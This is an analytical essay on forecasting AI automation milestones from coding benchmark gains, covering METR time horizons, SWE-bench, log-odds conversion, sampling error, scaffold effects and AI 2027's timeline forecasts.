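The group judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be accurate. The scenario predicted that coding agents would work more and more independently but remain unreliable, and that companies would find uses for them anyway. It also predicted that people would give agents instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. That did not happen on a large scale, but the group still counted the prediction as right in spirit. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue was also close to the actual figure of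 about $20 billion. These verdicts are plausible, but the forecasters were grading their own work, and a description is much easier to grade generously than a score is.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the calculation because of their age. These included the SWE-bench forecast, one of the scenario's clearest misses, so some of the increase may come from leaving it out.

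### From a saturated benchmark to full automation

AI 2027 also forecast a date for the "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding version of full coding automation. In one of the methods used, the forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench. They then listed the ways real coding work at an AI company is harder than RE-Bench, and added time for AI to overcome each one.

Epoch AI describes several ways in which RE-Bench differs from real AI research. RE-Bench problems are tidy, the AI quickly finds out whether a change has helped, and few tasks run in parallel, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code. An agent might therefore do very well on RE-Bench years before a company could hand over its programming to it.

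Suppose saturation takes one year and closing the gaps takes another two, so the milestone is three years away. If the forecaster is wrong about saturation by a factor of two, the milestone is two and a half or four years away. The same error about the gaps gives a wider range, from two years to five.

The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but nobody can check an estimate of the gaps between the benchmark and the milestone until the milestone arrives. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same timelines research, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

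In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later, so success at predicting scores does not show who is right about the gaps. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such machines are decades away. They disagree mainly about how much a high score means rather than how fast scores will rise.

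### A trend that proved too slow

Forecasters can also go wrong by trusting an established trend. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a straight line to the logarithms of METR's 50% time horizons for leading models released in 2023 and 2024. The eight leading models released later all had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted. At the average pace since 2023, that gap equals about eight months of progress.

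The eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be, because a single speed-up in progress would put every later model above the old line. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may also have affected the result.

Many of these models came out in 2025, when forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, so whether AI beat expectations that year depends on the measure. The SWE-bench score was already above 70% and had little room left to rise, while a time horizon has no upper limit.

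Malo and colleagues extended the trend for all models since 2023 and forecast a horizon of one 40-hour working week around December 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has reportedly reached about that level already, though on a revised set of tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which now also looks low.

### The forecasts of 2026

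Members of the AI Futures Project have revised their forecasts repeatedly, moving them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. One milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

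The AI Futures Project gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as one reason. Another was that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by more than six months. The change may well have been justified, but part of the shift in the forecast came from lowering the threshold rather than from faster progress.

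By August the group preferred a method that needs no time horizon. It takes the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts one, and assumes the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a twentyfold speed-up at the milestone. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

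| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Time to a twentyfold speed-up | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |

The second row uses a doubling time that the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The third uses the top of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is too low. Reasonable inputs, none of which is a benchmark score, thus give dates eighteen months apart.

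In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone goes beyond full coding automation because it includes deciding what to research. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

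Their main reason is METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this they infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Several simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027.

That last result deserves less weight than the others. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability below 4% even under the most aggressive version of the model. The February date therefore comes from runs that the forecasters had recently considered very unlikely, and the forecasters have not worked out why the model was wrong. The low end of METR's range for the total speed-up is also only 1.3 times. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts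 the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Thresholds set by AI companies

AI companies also decide in advance which results would show that a model has become dangerous or can automate research. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had four risk levels for each of several abilities, including "model autonomy", which covers an AI's ability to improve itself. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey gave a 65% chance that the risk level for model autonomy would rise from low to medium in 2025, and it did. The survey's question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. A company's threshold is a risky milestone to forecast because the company can change it.

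Anthropic has used a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified as one sign of whether its models could automate research. High scores on the hardest tasks have turned out to be weak evidence that they can. Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it solved at least 20 of the 45 that engineers had expected to take more than an hour, and probably many more. But according to a statement by Sam McCandlish carried by ETV Bharat, METR studied Anthropic's stronger internal models this autumn and concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

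Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI development. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, according to a comment thezvi quotes. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

The answer could depend heavily on how Anthropic measures acceleration. The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimates that the models themselves are improving only about twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. But the employees may be greatly overestimating their gains, as experienced programmers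 did in METR's early 2025 trial.

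## Computing a base rate and applying it to a one-year gain of fifteen points

Most of these forecasts and thresholds came from judgement or extending a trend. None started from a count of how often a rise in coding scores had led to a milestone, and nobody appears to have published such a count. A forecaster who wants this base rate has to build it from a short record.

### The nearest published evidence

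*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines the narrower question of whether programmers finish more work when they get a model with a higher score. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and access returned on 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro (69.2% against 80.0%).

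Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public GitHub projects and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so chance could explain the difference.

Developers who upgraded to newer Claude models during 2026 showed no improvement either. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, but across five upgrades the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to 10.2%).

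The merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who then switched were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged. Developers also merged 95% of the pull requests Hua sampled themselves, so a merge shows only that the developer considered the work done. The share merged within an hour had more room to rise, since it started at about 77%, but it did not change either.

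Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. If so, a better model makes no difference until developers start assigning harder tasks, and that change may take longer than a week or a nineteen-day suspension. The study is good evidence that gains of this size have little immediate effect on merged work, but it can't rule out a milestone a year later.

### A base rate from two milestones

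For each milestone, the table shows how far scores on the benchmark then in use had risen since that benchmark's launch. It dates assisted coding to the 2022 Copilot experiment and supervised delegation to the February 2025 preview of Claude Code. The figure for assisted coding uses the higher of the two estimates of Copilot's score.

| Milestone | Benchmark | Score at launch | Score at milestone | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
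|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted coding | HumanEval | 28.8% | 46.3% | 17.5 | 0.76 |
| Supervised delegation | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 71.7% | 38.5 | 1.63 |
| Unsupervised delegation | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | Open at 95.0% | More than 61.8 | More than 3.64 |
| Full coding automation | SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | Open at 95.0% | More than 61.8 | More than 3.64 |

Even Anthropic has not fully automated coding, and The Indian Express reports that human researchers there remain in control. However, METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

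The average rise for the two milestones already reached is 28 points. At fifteen points a year, the next milestone would then take about 22 months. But with only two cases, and those far apart, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −105 to 161 points, which is wider than the whole scale. Reasonable changes to the table also change the average substantially.

| Change to the table | Average rise in points | Average rise in log-odds |
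|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1.2 |
| Drop assisted coding | 39 | 1.6 |
| Drop supervised delegation | 18 | 0.8 |
| Date assisted coding to Copilot's preview in June 2021 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Date assisted coding to after METR's early-2025 trial | At least 51 | At least 2.5 |
| Date supervised delegation to Devin's launch | 15 | 1.4 |
| Date supervised delegation to wide adoption in mid-2026 | 40 | 2.2 |
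| Measure supervised delegation from the launch of the original SWE-bench | 35 | 2.3 |
| Count both open milestones as if they arrived at 95.0% | 45 | 2.4 |

Dating supervised delegation to Devin's launch almost halves the average in points but raises it in log-odds, because the score started very low, rising from 2.0% to 13.9% on the original SWE-bench. The row starting at the launch of the original SWE-bench uses GPT-4o's scores on both benchmarks to link the two scales.

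The launch score is also a poor starting point, because it depends on how hard the benchmark's developers made the tasks. Models had almost saturated HumanEval before supervised delegation arrived. On BigCodeBench, which tests whether models can use many different software libraries, Michels and colleagues put the best scores at around 60% in mid-2026. A base rate computed from either benchmark would be very different from one computed from SWE-bench Verified.

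Leaving out the milestones that AI hasn't reached makes the average too low, because scores have already risen more for each of them than they did for either completed milestone. Counting them as reached today gives only a lower limit on the average. The two unreached milestones also use the same 61.8-point rise on the same benchmark, so they aren't independent observations.

### Measuring the gap in task length

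Time horizons avoid some of these problems because they have no upper limit. Lee gives METR's 50% horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which came out a few months after the Copilot experiment, and 40 minutes for o1, which came out two months before Claude Code. The horizon grew about 80-fold between the two milestones. If unsupervised delegation needs another 80-fold increase, it would arrive when the horizon reaches about 53 hours, slightly longer than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

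But supervised delegation could equally be dated to the end of 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The horizon then grows 636-fold between the milestones, and another increase of that size gives about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Moving one date by less than a year therefore changes the predicted threshold by a factor of more than 60. There is also no reason to expect equal gaps between milestones, because they are defined by how people work.

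### How often a milestone followed a fifteen-point year

A count of rises gives a probability more directly. Three periods in which a leading score rose by at least fifteen points a year have had a full year of follow-up:

| Period of rising scores | Average gain per year | New milestone in the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, July 2021 to March 2023 | 23 points | No |
| HumanEval, March 2023 to June 2024 | 20 points | Supervised delegation, February 2025 |
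| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to August 2025 | 41 points | No |

The milestone fell in one of the three follow-up years, a frequency of 33% with a 95% interval from 1% to 91%. Redating supervised delegation does not change the count, because a single milestone can fall in only one of those years. It falls in the year after GPT-4 if dated to Devin's launch in March 2024, and after the 2024–25 rise if dated to wide adoption in mid-2026.

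The record also has no comparison group, because at least one leading coding benchmark has been rising by fifteen or more points a year in every year since mid-2021. A forecaster therefore can't learn from it whether milestones are more common after such a gain. The count mostly measures how often milestones arrive regardless of scores.

AI reached two milestones in the 5.4 years between June 2021 and November 2026. The count falls to one if we exclude assisted coding because Copilot's preview came before the first HumanEval score. If milestones arrive at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−r). That chance is 17% if we count one milestone and 31% if we count two. Even with two, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 74%.

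A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a new milestone of some kind next year is 17% to 31%. The rate of milestones may now be higher because AI has been improving faster. Doubling the rate would raise the chance to 31% to 52%, but that is probably too large a correction, since about half of the record already comes from the faster period.

### Fifteen points from different starting scores

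A fifteen-point gain can represent very different amounts of progress depending on the starting score. The table applies the log-odds conversion to four starting scores, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Gain in score | Rise in log-odds | Odds of success multiplied by | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 1.56 | 4.8 | 16% |
| 40% to 55% | 0.61 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 65% to 80% | 0.77 | 2.2 | 43% |
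| 80% to 95% | 1.56 | 4.8 | 75% |

The rises from 5% to 20% and from 80% to 95% are equal in log-odds, but they matter differently to someone using the agent. After the first rise, the agent still fails four tasks in five. After the second, it fails one in twenty, so a reviewer has a quarter as many failures to catch as before.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate roughly how long each gain should take. Between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, one unit of log-odds on SWE-bench Verified corresponded to about nine index points. At 14 index points a year, a rise from 80% to 95% should take about a year, and a rise from 65% to 80% only six months. If the rise from 65% to 80% takes a full year, progress on that benchmark has been slow. The conversion is rough because, between neighbouring models in that period, a unit of log-odds corresponded to anything from 6 to 13 index points.

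SWE-bench Verified provides a real example of a gain close to fifteen points. The leading score rose from 80.9% in November 2025 to 95.0% in June 2026, a gain of 14.1 points, or 1.50 in log-odds. Failed tasks fell from about 96 to 25. This took 28 weeks rather than a year, and in the same period the index rose 12.5 points between the two models with those scores. Unsupervised delegation was still not routine five months later.

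With a ceiling of 90%, the rise from 65% to 80% is a log-odds gain of ln(80/10) − ln(65/25), or 1.12, compared with 0.77 for a ceiling of 100%. The model has gone from failing 25 points' worth of solvable tasks to failing 10. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a ceiling of 100% would underestimate the gain by about a third. Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified rules out a ceiling of 90% for that benchmark.

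### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a sample of the tasks its developers could have chosen, and a different sample would give a different score. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% margin is about twice that. The margin for a gain combines the errors of both scores.

| Number of tasks | Margin on a score of 80% | Margin on a gain from 65% to 80% | 95% interval for the gain |
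|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±12.2 points | 3 to 27 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±5.5 points | 10 to 20 points |

On a 100-task benchmark, a measured gain of fifteen points could reflect almost no progress or nearly twice the expected gain. Companies rarely publish uncertainty intervals for these gains. Hua calculates an interval of 6.4 to 15.2 points for Claude Fable 5's 10.8-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

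These margins treat the two scores as independent, but both models attempt the same tasks, so a forecaster with task-by-task results can calculate a more accurate margin. Suppose 20% of the benchmark's tasks are solved only by the newer model and 5% only by the older one. The gain is still fifteen points, but the margin shrinks to ±9.3 points on 100 tasks and ±4.2 on 500. However, tasks from the same software project tend to resemble each other, so the margin should be wider if the benchmark draws on only a few projects.

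Choosing the best of many entries inflates the top score, and the margins of error do not include this bias. Suppose twenty systems each have a true pass rate of 80%, and their luck is independent. The top one would score about 87% on average on 100 tasks and 83% on 500. If last year's score came from a single entry and this year's is the best of twenty, selection could account for up to half of a fifteen-point gain on the 100-task benchmark. The real bias is smaller because all the systems face the same tasks, so they share some of their luck. It also mostly cancels if both years had a similar number of entries.

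### Gains that do not come from a better model

A change of scaffold can produce a gain of this size without any improvement in the model. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench when a search program picked the files for it, and about 12.5% with SWE-agent. That gain is only 10.8 points, but in log-odds it is 2.11, which is larger than any of the fifteen-point gains above.

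The cleanest way to measure this effect is to hold the model constant. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, in 35 successive releases of the same scaffold, Qwen Code, twice on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the test can detect large shifts between releases but not small ones. A forecaster can do the same by running last year's model in this year's scaffold and subtracting the improvement from the one-year gain.

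The measured gain also depends on who runs the test. Michels and colleagues report that Scale AI's own runs on SWE-bench Pro reached at most about 59% to 61%, while the top company-reported score was 80.0%. Scale had not yet tested the newest models, so the 20-point gap is partly due to differences between models. But using a Scale score as the starting point and a company-reported score as the endpoint could produce a fifteen-point gain even if the models had not improved.

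Contamination inflates a gain only if it adds more to the newer score than to the older one. If familiar tasks add five points to the older score and ten to the newer, five of the fifteen points should be subtracted. Weak tests can inflate a gain even when they are equally weak in both years, because they add more points to high scores than to low ones. Michels and colleagues cite an audit in which about one in five patches counted as solutions from leading SWE-bench agents were wrong. If that share applied in both years, a rise from 65% to 80% would really be a rise from 52% to 64%, or 12 points.

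Companies can also train a model for the benchmark itself. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that gains from further training on SWE-bench did not consistently carry over to other coding tasks, even in the same codebase. Such a gain can be real and reproducible but still be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a programmer's wider work. The paper acknowledges that improvements reported across many benchmarks are stronger evidence, so it makes sense to check a rise on one benchmark against results on others.

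### Fifteen points on the Epoch index

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts a normal year of recent progress at about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These points are a different unit from percentage points.

Epoch AI says that, when it launched the index, a rule of thumb of five index points per doubling of METR's time horizon roughly held. At that rate, a gain of fifteen points is three doublings, which would make the tasks AI can complete eight times as long. The result depends heavily on the number of points per doubling. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, combined with a gain of 14 index points a year, implies 4.2 points per doubling, so fifteen points would make tasks about 12 times as long. At seven points per doubling, they would be only 4.4 times as long.

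The year from April 2025 to April 2026 allows a check. The record on the index rose by 14.7 points, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which predicts horizons 7.6 times as long. The longest measured 50% horizon rose from about 110 minutes for o3 to about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.7 times as long. This is close to the prediction, but METR's interval for Mythos Preview is consistent with anything from about 5 to 30 times, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 22 percentage points in roughly the same period, so a fifteen-point gain on the index was not equivalent to a fifteen-point gain on that benchmark.

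The index values are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 148.0 to 152.7 for Claude Opus 4.5. If those errors are independent, the 12.5-point difference between the models has a 90% interval of roughly 8.5 to 16.5 points. At five points per doubling of task length, that range corresponds to tasks between 3 and 10 times as long.

An eightfold increase in the length of METR tasks that AI can complete does not necessarily mean an eightfold increase at work. Between March and October 2026, Epoch's trend rose by about eight points, which corresponds to tasks 3.2 times as long. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the length for 50% success grew only 2.6-fold, and the length for 80% success barely changed. Similarly, Hua found that losing Fable 5 made no visible difference to merged work, although the model scores 4.8 index points above Opus 4.8,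 or about one doubling in task length.

### Adding a second year

Suppose the first year's gain repeats. A forecaster can add another fifteen points, or add the same rise in log-odds.

| First year | Second year, straight line | Second year, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 35% | 54% |
| 40% to 55% | 70% | 69% |
| 65% to 80% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% to 95% | 110% (impossible) | 99% |

The two methods give similar results in the middle of the scale but diverge towards the ends. After a first-year rise from 65% to 80%, the log-odds method gives a second-year gain of only ten points for the same improvement in ability. If scores cannot exceed 90%, the second-year forecast falls to 86.5%.

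Past scores show how each method would have done. Each row below extends an earlier gain at the same pace.

| Trend used | Forecast for | Straight line | Log-odds | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, July 2021 to March 2023 | June 2024 | 96% | 87% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to August 2025 | August 2026 | 116% | 94.5% | At least 95% |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2024 to December 2025 | December 2026 | 90% | 88% | At least 95% |

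On the same benchmark, forecasting in log-odds worked extremely well from an August start and badly from a December start. The December period began just after o3's jump and ended before the jump of April 2026, so it covered only the slow months between them. Forecasting in log-odds can't produce an impossible score, but it doesn't remove the risk of starting in an unusual month.

Forecasts of task length diverge much more in the second year. The next table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours and assumes a 40-hour working week. Its slow pace follows a scenario in *METR Time Horizons* in which growth returns to the long-run doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that doubling time at 196 days.

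| Assumed growth | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling every 7 months | 1.3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 14 index points a year, 5 per doubling | 2.8 weeks | 19 weeks |
| One doubling every 3.6 months | 4 weeks | 41 weeks |
| 3.6 months in the first year, 7 in the second | 4 weeks | 13 weeks |

After two years, the fastest assumption gives a horizon more than nine times as long as the slowest. The two score forecasts, 95% and 90%, are only five points apart, but by the informal rule linking failure rates to horizons, which has overshot before, 95% corresponds to tasks about four times as long as 90% does.

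The uncertainty in Epoch's trend grows quickly. For 1 January 2027, less than seven months after the last model used in the fit, the trend gives 170 points, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. That ten-point range corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of four, in task length.

### A procedure for forecasters

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates what time horizon and reliability the milestone requires on METR's tasks, then forecasts when AI will reach them. It doesn't use a points threshold. This is better than assuming a milestone every so many points, because the forecaster has to state the assumption that matters most. The steps below combine this approach with the checks on the score.

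1. Define the milestone and how to date it before looking at the scores. For unsupervised delegation, this includes the share of teams that must work that way.
2. Write down both scores with the date, model, scaffold, number of attempts and tester. If the set-ups differ, run one of the models in both, or widen the range by the likely effect.
3. Calculate the sampling margin for the gain. If it includes zero, the benchmark has not shown any progress.
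4. Estimate the ceiling and convert the gain to log-odds. Compare it with the change on the Epoch index and on at least one benchmark with new, unpublished tasks.
5. Start with a 17% to 31% chance of some new milestone in the next year, then adjust for the particular one. An increase needs a reason other than the fifteen-point gain, since nearly every recent year has had one.
6. Choose the task length and success rate that the milestone requires, and calculate the date with both a slow and a fast doubling time. Repeat this with results from real work, where patches also have to satisfy a reviewer.
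7. Publish a range, the assumption that moves it most and a date for checking it.

Suppose a forecaster decides in step 6 that a milestone needs 80% success on 40-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in April 2026, so the horizon must grow tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings. That takes until April 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and until March 2028 if it is seven months. If the forecaster starts from the October 2026 estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI's own research tasks, the horizon must grow 150-fold, or by 7.2 doublings, which the same doubling times put between late 2028 and the end of 2030. The choice of starting tasks changes the date more than the choice of doubling time in this example, and the 80% horizon at OpenAI has recently grown more slowly than either doubling time implies.

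A forecaster should abandon the extrapolation, rather than widen its range, if the gain disappears when the older model runs in the newer scaffold or when the test environment blocks access to published fixes. The same is true if the score is so close to the ceiling that a handful of tasks decides the result, as on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. A gain that does not appear on fresh tasks gives no basis for predicting wider ability, and neither does a benchmark that leaves out what the milestone requires, such as deciding what a program should do.

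A forecast should be revised when the pace of progress changes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a forecast whose 20th and 80th percentiles for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 were about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already close to the 20th percentile with most of the year left. The forecaster did not take such a noisy estimate literally, but still concluded that the forecast had been too low.
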